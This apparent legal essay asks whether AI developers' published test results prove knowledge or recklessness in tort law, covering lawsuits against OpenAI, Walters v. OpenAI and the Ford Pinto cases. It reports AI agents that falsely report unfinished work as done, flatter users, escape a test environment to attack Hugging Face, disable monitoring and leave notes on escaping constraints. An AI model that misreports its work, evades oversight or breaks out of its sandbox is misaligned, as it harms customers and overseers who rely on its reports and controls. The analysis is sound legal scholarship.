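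The bookkeeping developer could make a similar argument. If each session saves the customer $5 of work, a million sessions are worth $5,000,000, about 18 times the expected loss. That would justify selling the agent, but not without the checker, which would have prevented most of the loss and kept nearly all of the benefit. A developer that defends a release by its benefits has to show that the missing precaution would have sacrificed them, for example by causing a long delay.

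The argument is harder when no known precaution works. Weil, a legal scholar, claims that negligence law cannot reach such cases because a court could not name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug maker's duty as a continuum from a warning to a stronger warning to taking the drug off the market. In his view, a developer that defends an egregiously dangerous model by saying it could not reduce the danger would invite punitive damages. His reply is convincing for grave harm, but a developer could reasonably release a useful agent that carries a small risk of modest financial loss.

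The developer's response to its own finding is often the best evidence of its attitude to the risk. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat a system's safety architecture as evidence of its developer's standard of care. A log checker, an alert to the owner and a rule that a person must confirm each tax filing would all help the defence. The bookkeeping developer should also have rerun the pressure test after adding its check, because without a second test it could only hope that the check had reduced the risk it knew about.

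A California case cited on Justia's legal reference page *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* shows what conscious disregard of a known standard can look like. A psychiatric hospital was accused of knowingly breaking staffing rules. The court held that a jury could see such conduct, as part of a practice of cutting costs, as "qualitatively different than simple negligence". xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate above the company's own limit is only partly similar, because the limit was not a legal rule and xAI gave the model's intended use, rather than cost, as its reason.

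### Avoiding the test

A developer might try to avoid knowing about a risk by not testing for it. The US Supreme Court considered deliberate ignorance in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. To establish wilful blindness, the Court required proof that the company believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately acted to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected a looser test of deliberate indifference to a known risk, but it found enough evidence that the company had been wilfully blind.

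Under this rule, a developer might be wilfully blind if it saw worrying results in a pilot and cancelled the full test, or if it told its staff not to write the results down. A developer that never thought of running a pressure test is not wilfully blind. It is harder to classify a developer that suspected a problem and quietly left the test off its schedule, because a court could see that as either a deliberate action or mere inaction.

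State courts need not follow a federal patent decision in tort cases, and claimants have another route under the *Restatement*. The silent rival's managers may have read in other developers' cards that agents under pressure report unfinished work as done. A claimant could argue that the managers therefore knew facts that made the risk obvious, even if they never tested their own agent. The rival would answer that another company's model is poor evidence about its own, and this answer is stronger if the rival trained its model differently.

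### Near-certainty across millions of uses

With the log checker in place, the developer in the example should still expect about 11 losses a year. If the losses occur independently, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 50,000. The developer is practically certain that its product will cost somebody money, which seems to meet the definition of knowledge.

Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, describes the common ranking of knowledge as more culpable than recklessness. In a 2012 article, Simons distinguished awareness that an act will harm a particular person from statistical knowledge, which is awareness that a large activity will harm someone. He gave a qualified defence of the law's tendency to treat statistical knowledge as less culpable. A comment to section 1 of the *Restatement (Third)* similarly limits knowledge of near-certain harm to cases involving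 a particular victim or a small class of potential victims in a localised area.

The bookkeeping example supports this limit. A firm that uses the agent for 50 sessions a year has about a 1 in 370 chance of a loss without the checker and 1 in 1,850 with it. If near-certainty that some customer would suffer a loss counted as knowledge, a developer would be a knowing wrongdoer whether or not it bought the checker. A tiny seller with a more dangerous agent might not count as one, because it had too few customers to be certain of a loss.

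Scale still matters to recklessness, because a large seller can spread the cost of a precaution over more customers. The developer's knowledge can also become more specific. For example, it may learn from its logs that 40 customers routinely threaten, in their instructions to the AI, to cancel the contract. Most of the risk lies with those customers, and the developer can write to them. If it has their names and does nothing, its knowledge is harder to describe as merely statistical.

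### Publication as a warning and as an admission

Publishing the finding helps a claimant prove that the developer knew of the risk, but it is also evidence of care and weakens a claim of concealment. A customer who read the card before buying would also struggle to argue that they relied on a promise of complete honesty.

The card's value as a warning depends on whether customers could act on it. A roofer wouldn't learn from a dishonesty rate in a long technical document that he should check the tax authority's receipt. A notice beside the agent's weekly report would be much more useful: "This agent sometimes reports failed filings as complete. Check the receipt." But such a specific warning is also a clearer admission that the developer knew about the risk, and claimants could quote it as evidence.

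Even a clear warning may not be enough. Product-liability law generally does not let a maker rely on a warning if it could reasonably have adopted a safer design, and the log checker is such a design. Rane's proposals would give publication more weight by letting a developer rebut some legal presumptions against it if it released full analyses of its model's behaviour and showed that independent testers had examined a representative sample of real uses. A card with a single rate is less thorough than that.

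Warnings to buyers may do little to protect other people. Suppose a second bank lends to the roofing company after reading accounts that the agent falsely marked as complete. The bank never saw the card, did not agree to the developer's terms and could not have taken precautions against an agent it had not heard of. The warning may still protect the bank indirectly if it leads the roofing company to check the accounts. But if the developer knows that buyers tend to ignore the warning, it has less reason to rely on them to protect others.

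### Why courts usually admit a card

The hearsay rule generally bars a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts an opposing party's own statement, and state courts have similar rules. The roofing company can therefore offer the developer's card as proof that the agent lied in 27% of the test cases. It can probably also use an outside tester's findings if the developer printed them in a way that showed it accepted them.

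The developer has less freedom to use the same document. The hearsay exemption covers only an opponent's statements, so the developer can't rely on it when offering its own card to prove that its safeguards work. It may need to call the engineers who ran the tests. It can still offer the card to show that it gave a warning or to show what its managers believed, since neither purpose requires the card to be accurate. If the claimant reads out only the damaging passage, the developer can ask the judge to admit other passages that the jury should in fairness consider with it.

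A judge may also exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The developer could argue that jurors would take 27% as the rate of lying in ordinary use. That is a real danger, but an expert can explain how the test worked, so exclusion is unlikely when the test closely resembles the events in the case. Privilege and the federal rule on repairs made after an injury rarely help the developer, because the developer itself published the card before the loss.

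### Ramakrishnan's proposals

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, would make negligence the main route to liability for general-purpose AI models. But he notes that courts usually refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the claimant and defendant have a contract or another special relationship. This gap bears directly on lying agents. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender that relied on an inaccurate audit report could not recover from the accountants for negligence because it was not their client. The second bank in the bookkeeping example is in much the same position.

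He proposes that developers owe a duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person did the same thing. He rejects a general duty to prevent financial loss as too broad. He bases his narrower duty partly on developers' public commitments to governments and partly on their special relationship to the misconduct, since they made the agent and its disposition to deceive. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud because the bank knew or should have known that the employee posed a special risk.

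A pressure test result showing that an AI agent hides failures resembles a record of an employee's earlier dishonesty, although an agent is not an employee and the New York court did not consider AI. To prove negligence, the claimant would not have to show that the developer actually knew the agent hid failures, only that it should have known.

Ramakrishnan's other proposal is a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the claimant could reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers conduct that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a person engaged in it, and the other covers conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety. The jury could then infer carelessness but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would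 lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

A false report that a tax return has been filed could meet either definition. The developer might answer that it had told customers in its card not to expect complete honesty, but few buyers would accept that a bookkeeping agent may invent a filing. The roofing company would still have to prove that the false report caused its loss. Under the stronger version, the developer would need to show what it had checked and why its safeguards seemed sufficient, so its pressure tests could become part of its defence.

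No court has to adopt these proposals, and they would remove the need to prove knowledge only for compensation. Punitive damages would still require reckless indifference or worse. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a company that investigates its own risks can create proof that it knew of them, which exposes it to punitive damages. Liability without fault would not solve this problem, he adds, because evidence of culpability would still increase what a developer had to pay. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer wrongfully injures someone and either did not take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident or had not employed independent experts to investigate such risks periodically. A developer that never tested for the risk and stayed silent could then owe more too.

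## What lawsuits against AI developers have done with their own test reports

Claimants have sued AI developers over suicides, shootings, dangerous medical advice, false statements and hacking by AI agents. Many of them quote the developer's own publications to support two kinds of claim. A **knowledge claim** is that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway. A **rushed-testing claim** is that the developer released the model before testing properly for the danger. A detailed system card helps to answer a rushed-testing claim, but it can also provide evidence for a knowledge claim.

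The table lists the main cases against OpenAI, which is the defendant in most of this litigation.

| Case | Alleged harm | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Walters, decided May 2025 | A false statement about a radio host | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT invents facts |
| Seven private suits, November 2025 | Deaths and psychological harm among teenagers and adults | Early release despite internal warnings |
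| Florida, June 2026 | Suicide, shootings, compulsive use by children, unreliable answers | Knowledge and rushed testing |
| Lines, June 2026 | A user's worsening mental-health crisis | Knowledge and rushed testing |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, September 2026 | The hacking of Hugging Face | OpenAI knew that its agents were out of control |
| California, November 2026 | The same attack and other intrusions | OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards |

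### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable when they knew it was neither.

Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to prove what the company knew. OpenAI wrote that the model, when given unsafe input, "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida concludes that OpenAI has known for years that ChatGPT is "actually advising users" on how to commit dangerous acts.

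That conclusion goes further than the quotation, in which OpenAI described what the model might do in response to unsafe requests but did not say how often. Florida also left out words in which OpenAI described training the model on human feedback to behave better and conceded that faults remained. OpenAI then described further safeguards and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI's lawyers could ask the court to consider those passages too. They could also point out that the report is about GPT-4, whereas Florida attributes several of the gravest cases to a later model, GPT-4o.

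The quotation still helps Florida's ordinary negligence claim, because it makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot giving criminal advice.

Florida alleges that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o itself. According to the state, OpenAI learned in early 2024 of a forthcoming Google model, moved its own launch to the day before Google's, and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. Florida quotes an employee saying that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. It also alleges that OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later admitted that the testing had been "squeezed".

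The state takes the employee's remark from a news article, so it will probably need testimony or internal records to prove what happened. If it succeeds, it will have evidence of a specific decision by a named executive, which the GPT-4 report does not provide.

The two claims seem to conflict, because a company that tested too briefly to find a fault may not have known about it. But a claimant can plead both in the alternative, and the two can also be combined. OpenAI may have known from GPT-4 that its models sometimes gave dangerous advice, and then decided not to find out how often GPT-4o did so. That would fit the draft *Restatement* test, under which a person can be reckless if they know facts that make a danger obvious and fail to take an easy precaution. The precaution here would be a few more weeks of testing. OpenAI could answer that losing a race with Google was a considerable burden,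 but a jury might not accept that as a reason to risk lives.

### Florida's gross negligence claim

In its gross negligence count, Florida closely follows the wording of the state's punitive damages statute and alleges that the defendants' conduct was "so reckless or wanting in care" that it meets the statutory definition. As examples, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists urged and that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. When announcing the case, the Florida Attorney General's Office also accused the defendants of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

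The count incorporates the earlier allegations, including the one about the GPT-4 report, but does not single out that report. Florida's most serious accusation therefore depends mainly on rejected warnings and missing tests. The complaint gives developers at least as much reason to test longer as to publish less.

The state also alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger. Only "were aware" describes conscious disregard. Florida does not yet demand punitive damages but reserves the right to seek them.

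Florida names Altman as an individual defendant in the gross negligence count, but names only OpenAI in the fraudulent misrepresentation count. The state alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled the safety staff. If true, these facts would also help the state obtain punitive damages from the company, because they would tie the misconduct to its most senior manager.

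The state also cites two episodes to show Altman's attitude toward safety reviews. In December 2022, he allegedly assured OpenAI's board, which then learned otherwise about some of them, that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4. In 2023, he allegedly told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said a new model needed no safety review. The general counsel reportedly could not explain where Altman had got that impression. If true, these episodes would be evidence that Altman treated reviews as an obstacle, but neither shows that he knew of a particular danger in GPT-4o.

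Florida can win much of what it wants without proving recklessness. Its consumer-protection statute allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the statute, a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A published test result could meet that standard far more easily than it could prove conscious disregard.

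Florida also compares OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's known faults. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, including its business records, and the state alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

### The private suits over GPT-4o

Private claimants had already made similar accusations. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports on cases brought by the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center. The claimants allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

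The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in California, alleges in a single paragraph both that the defendants "knew their product was dangerous" and that Altman compressed months of safety testing into a week. As evidence that they knew, it quotes a warning from OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The timing of that warning is a problem for Lines. Florida's complaint dates it to 17 May 2024, when Jan Leike, a departing head of safety research, posted it online, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The post cannot show what Altman knew at the launch, although earlier private warnings in OpenAI's files might. Leike was also criticising the company's priorities in general and did not identify a fault in GPT-4o.

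Lines's lawyers also quote OpenAI's later admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this in April 2025 about an update it was withdrawing, so the admission is better evidence about that update and OpenAI's decisions afterwards than about the original release.

In a further post the next month, OpenAI disclosed that some expert testers had felt the updated model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, its other results looked good, and it released the update. A claimant could use this account to show that OpenAI went ahead after testers noticed a problem, although feeling that a model is slightly off is far from being aware of a substantial danger. The admission that there was no sycophancy test is more damaging, and it supports a claim of inadequate testing.

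Sycophancy and lying overlap but are not the same. A model that praises a business plan it otherwise describes as hopeless would be lying under Ren and colleagues' definition. A model that sincerely encourages a delusion would not be lying, but it could do just as much harm. A low dishonesty rate would therefore be a poor defence to many of these suits, and a high rate would often do little to support them.

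The Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) illustrates the mismatch. It alleges that after Scott Winters uploaded medical records to ChatGPT, GPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control automatic functions such as heart rate, and drew up a recovery plan. It also alleges that GPT-4o convinced him that medical care was unnecessary and potentially lethal. If OpenAI had published poor results on a test of medical advice, they would help his case more than a finding that GPT-4o lies when told to promote a zoo.

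According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, eight states brought related cases against OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The Associated Press reports that the states also accuse the company of deceiving adults by giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

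Other claims depend on what OpenAI knew about one user. Reuters counts more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If OpenAI saw that activity before the shooting, its knowledge was much more specific than anything a system card could establish. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

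### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is about the company's testing itself. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when it experiments with models. The state also alleges that OpenAI ran models without these safeguards in an environment they could escape, and failed to notice when they did. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days.

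In its complaint, the state comes close to treating model deception as proof of the developer's state of mind. It alleges that OpenAI is "well aware" that its models can take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. A pressure test could support that allegation if OpenAI had run it before July. But some of the OpenAI publications the state cites came out after the attack, including an October report about agents that disabled monitoring and, as the Associated Press notes, a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. These reports are better evidence of a continuing danger, which matters for a court order, than of what OpenAI knew in July.

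As evidence of OpenAI's earlier knowledge, the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) notes that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state also alleges that, before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped. Which verb applies could decide whether OpenAI was reckless, because a company must notice a sign to ignore it but may only be negligent if it misses one. OpenAI's account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face suggests that it missed the signs, but the state cites the same account as evidence of poor monitoring.

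The California Attorney General's Office calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", a number based on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. To prove what OpenAI knew before the attack, the state would also have to show how many of these cases the company had discovered by then. For example, an intrusion into Australian government websites in June helps prove prior knowledge only if OpenAI found out about it before the July test.

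OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. The Vanguard USA lists OpenAI's steps, which included publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one and notifying affected organisations. Pusateri also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the attorney general and said the company had found no other incident as severe, according to Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

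This reply is a good answer to an accusation that OpenAI concealed the attack, but a weaker answer to the accusation that it took too little care beforehand. Pusateri's argument that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge could help or hurt OpenAI. Industry practice is some evidence of reasonable care, but a danger that every laboratory recognises is also easier to foresee. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI, in its own account, called the attack a "warning shot". That phrase implies that the attack gave notice of a future danger, while the state argues that OpenAI already had notice.

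The court might never have to decide whether OpenAI was reckless. California sued for unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community). It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. The state can obtain these without proving the level of fault that California law requires for punitive damages. Knowledge may still matter to the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court based lead-paint makers' liability on proof that they knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint.

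The case could also produce better evidence for other claimants. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery might provide a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

### Earlier lawsuits and demands over the same attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in September. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The group relies on a California law against intentional, unauthorised access to computers (*Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, California Political Review, 2026). OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company intended the intrusion, whatever its agents were trying to do.

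The group may not reach that stage. California's unfair-competition law generally requires a private claimant to have lost money or property, and the group says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Fifteen other state attorneys general wrote to Altman in August. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites earlier tests, including some in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, as evidence that OpenAI was on notice. The attorneys general also cite an agent that apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. They took these examples from news reports and have not proved them. But evidence from before the attack is much more useful for establishing what OpenAI knew than the company's later disclosures are.

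The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of earlier incidents, hacking evaluations and any recommendations for additional safeguards, and warned that a court could punish the company if it didn't. A developer that expects a lawsuit therefore cannot safely delete the records of an unflattering test, though it can still decide not to run further tests.

They also asked OpenAI to stop all evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it can show that it can run them safely. This is direct official pressure against a kind of safety test, but they object to the danger of running the test, not to its findings. The bookkeeping agent's developer could run its pressure test on imaginary accounts with no connection to a real bank or tax authority, so that objection would hardly apply.

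### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A system card can also show that a developer broke a promise. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching a new California law that requires large developers to follow their own published safety policies. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as a high cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that the company had released it without the extra safeguards its policy required for such a model.

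OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. The company told Fortune (2026) that the model had completed its full testing process, "as detailed in the publicly released system card", and had not shown that ability. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused the company of refusing to admit that it had released the model without following its plan or updating it first.

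Both sides therefore relied on the same card, the watchdog citing its risk rating and OpenAI its tests of autonomy. They disagreed about what the company's policy meant, which is easier to settle than how much harm a model will cause. But a developer that misread its policy in good faith would not be reckless merely because it broke the policy.

xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 above its own limit on dishonesty looks like a simpler case, but it came before the California law took effect.

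### How a Georgia court treated known errors

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the closest a court has come to deciding whether a developer's knowledge of its model's faults is itself evidence that the developer is to blame. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. The journalist soon established that this was false and never published it. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

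Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because a prudent company would not release a system that it knows makes up statements about people. The judge rejected this argument because it would have imposed strict liability, making OpenAI liable for any false statement no matter how careful it had been. Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, while OpenAI had evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and had warned users to expect them.

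As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, which in defamation law means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The judge held that general awareness of ChatGPT's errors was not enough, because nobody at OpenAI knew of this particular statement or had reason to doubt it.

The ruling would help a developer whose card reports only that its model sometimes lies. It suggests a claimant needs evidence of a more specific danger, or of a precaution the developer should have taken. But its influence may be limited, because it is the decision of one state trial court and the judge also based the result on findings that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact and that Walters had no recoverable damages. Recklessness in defamation also concerns doubts about the truth of a particular statement,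 whereas in a product case a company can disregard a danger without knowing which customer will suffer or what the model will say.

In another early ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also from May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims over her son's suicide survive a motion to dismiss by the maker of a chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties later settled, so no jury decided what the company knew.

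No court appears to have ruled on whether a published system card proves recklessness. The allegations of fault in the Florida complaint and the state's central allegations in the California complaint rely on general warnings, accounts from former employees and incidents in which agents escaped control, rather than on a measured dishonesty rate.

The roofing company would bring stronger evidence than Walters did. The agent's developer had watched it report unfinished tasks as done, the same fault that caused the company's loss. The company could also name a better precaution, the program that compares the agent's reports with its activity logs. The judge's objection that Walters was asking for strict liability would not apply, because a developer could avoid blame by buying the program. The developer's best defense would be the automatic check it did add, and its success would depend on how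 many false reports the developer knew the check would miss.

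## How juries treat companies that measured a risk and went ahead

Juries have judged companies in other industries that tested a product, found a danger and sold the product anyway. Researchers have also given members of the public similar hypothetical cases to learn what makes them punish a company.

### Ford's crash tests

In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

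Justice Tamura described Ford's crash tests in the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford had tested prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the car would meet a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks in a 20-mile-per-hour crash. The Pinto failed. At 21 miles per hour, the impact punctured the fuel tank, and in at least one test fuel entered the driver's compartment. Ford also tested modified Pintos and other vehicles. Those with a rubber bladder inside the tank, reinforcing beams at the rear or a tank above the axle passed at similar or higher speeds, so Ford had evidence that the leaks could be prevented.

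The remedies were cheap. Lengthwise beams would have cost $2.40 per car, and a bladder between $5.25 and $8. For $15.30, less than 1% of the Pinto's $2,000 target price, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision like Gray's at 34 to 38 miles per hour by combining several changes. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that top managers knew about the danger and the cheap remedies but went ahead to save money. Other evidence supported him. At a meeting in April 1971, for example, managers discussed a report on the savings from postponing the changes.

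The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge made him choose between accepting $3.5 million in punitive damages and facing a new trial. The Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award, which was less than 3% of the punitive damages the jury had set.

The court found substantial evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the probability of injury. A court reviewing a verdict for substantial evidence must resolve conflicts in the evidence in the winner's favour, so the court's account here is not a neutral history. The trial judge had also refused to require clear and convincing evidence of malice. California now requires it, so a claimant with the same evidence would find the case harder to win today.

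The judge in Grimshaw told jurors that they could infer malice from conscious disregard of the "possible results" of Ford's conduct. Ford argued, as AI developers could, that almost any design decision would meet that test, because a safer design is almost always possible. The Court of Appeal agreed that the proper test was probable injury, but it let the verdict stand, partly because Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injury was virtually certain. A system card that reports only that a model can lie shows that injury is possible, but doesn't show that it is probable.

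### The memo that the jury did not see

The popular version of the Pinto story, in which Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would cost less than fixing the car, is based on a real calculation. Ford's staff compared a cost of $137 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, with benefits of $49.5 million, including $200,000 for each of 180 deaths avoided.

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, explains that Ford prepared the memo for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The memo covered cars and light trucks in general, not the Pinto's vulnerability to rear impacts, and the $200,000 came from the regulator's figures. It dates from 1973, after Gray's crash, and the judge kept it from the Grimshaw jury. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, Schwartz also found that rear-end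 explosions in Pintos had not killed thousands of people; the federal count was 27.

The popular version continued to appear after the correction. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (2000), MacCoun wrote that Ford had used the analysis to reject an $11 alteration to each Pinto. A book review from the Cato Institute also describes the $200,000 figure as part of a study of the Pinto's design.

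The verdict in Grimshaw therefore does not show that jurors punished Ford for putting a price on life in that memo. Jurors did hear about the 1971 report on the savings from delay, and the Court of Appeal condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". But the jurors also heard about the failed tests, the cheap remedies and Ford's decision to do nothing, which would have made a strong case without any calculation.

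### General Motors, Chrysler and Meta

Later verdicts against carmakers were larger and just as hard to interpret. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) in a case about people who were burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi attributes the award partly to GM's written analysis of fire risks and of what design changes would cost. The trial judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

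Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risk, gives a second example. Sergio Jimenez, aged six, died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. His family's lawyers argued that Chrysler had analysed the defective latch and failed to repair it, and a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Chrysler estimated that the repair would cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, but said the latch posed no significant risk. A federal appeals court overturned the punitive award in 2001.

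The lawyers claimed that Chrysler had decided it would be cheaper to conceal the defect and fight the resulting lawsuits than to admit and repair it. A juror who believed them could have punished Chrysler for concealing the defect, for failing to repair it or for comparing the costs.

Two juries reached verdicts against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on consecutive days in March 2026. The Stanford Law School commentary *Architectural Negligence* summarises both. In *New Mexico v. Meta*, the jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children, and the civil penalties came to $375 million. In *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, a California jury found both companies negligent in designing and running their platforms. It blamed design features for addiction and harm to mental health, and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

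The smaller award, in K.G.M., is better evidence about recklessness because it included punitive damages, which California law does not allow for carelessness alone. New Mexico won its larger award as penalties under a consumer-protection law.

According to Stanford Law School, the claimants won these cases through discovery. New Mexico's jurors saw Meta's internal documents, employee warnings that the company had disregarded, and evidence from Operation MetaPhile, the attorney general's undercover investigation. California's jurors saw similar evidence of what the companies knew and what they chose to build. With so much other evidence, it is hard to tell how much the companies' own research contributed to the verdicts. A rejected warning is better evidence of managers' attitudes than a study is, and the undercover evidence came from the state's investigation, not from Meta's research.

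### Viscusi's experiment

An experiment can vary one fact while holding the others constant. Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident and asked what punitive damages, if any, the company should pay.

Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, describes the design in his review of a book that collects this and related experiments. In every version, the company knew that a line of its cars had a defective electrical system, which led to ten burn deaths a year, and it decided not to change the design. Viscusi varied three things:

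- whether the company had compared the costs and benefits of a repair before deciding;
- whether it valued a life at about $800,000, based on average court compensation, or at $4 million, based on figures from the federal safety regulator;
- whether it had mistakenly overestimated the cost of saving each life.

The higher value is closer to sound economics. Viscusi (2015) explains in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that economists usually derive the value of a statistical life from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 workers receives $910 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the group receives $9.1 million for one expected death. Court compensation is much lower because it mainly replaces what a family has lost, such as the dead person's earnings.

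The value a company assigns to each life affects which repairs it will make. If a repair would prevent all ten deaths a year, a company that values each life at $800,000 would spend up to $8 million a year on it. A company that uses $4 million would spend up to $40 million, so it would make many repairs that the first company would refuse.

The mock jurors made larger punitive awards against companies that had done an analysis. The median award was ten times as high as for companies that had not, and the geometric mean, an average that limits the influence of enormous awards, was one and a half times as high. Awards were also larger against companies that used the higher value of life than against those that used the lower one, with a median nearly three times as high and a geometric mean 20% higher. Viscusi suggests that jurors took the company's figure as an anchor, a starting point from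 which they adjusted their own award.

The tenfold difference overstates the strength of the evidence. The geometric means differ much less, and Feigenson points out that the effect of doing an analysis missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If doing an analysis had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

The experiment also provides weaker evidence about whether jurors award punitive damages than about how much they award. In its working-paper abstract, *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) claims that a risk analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but in the published abstract it claims only that a sound analysis did not make them less likely.

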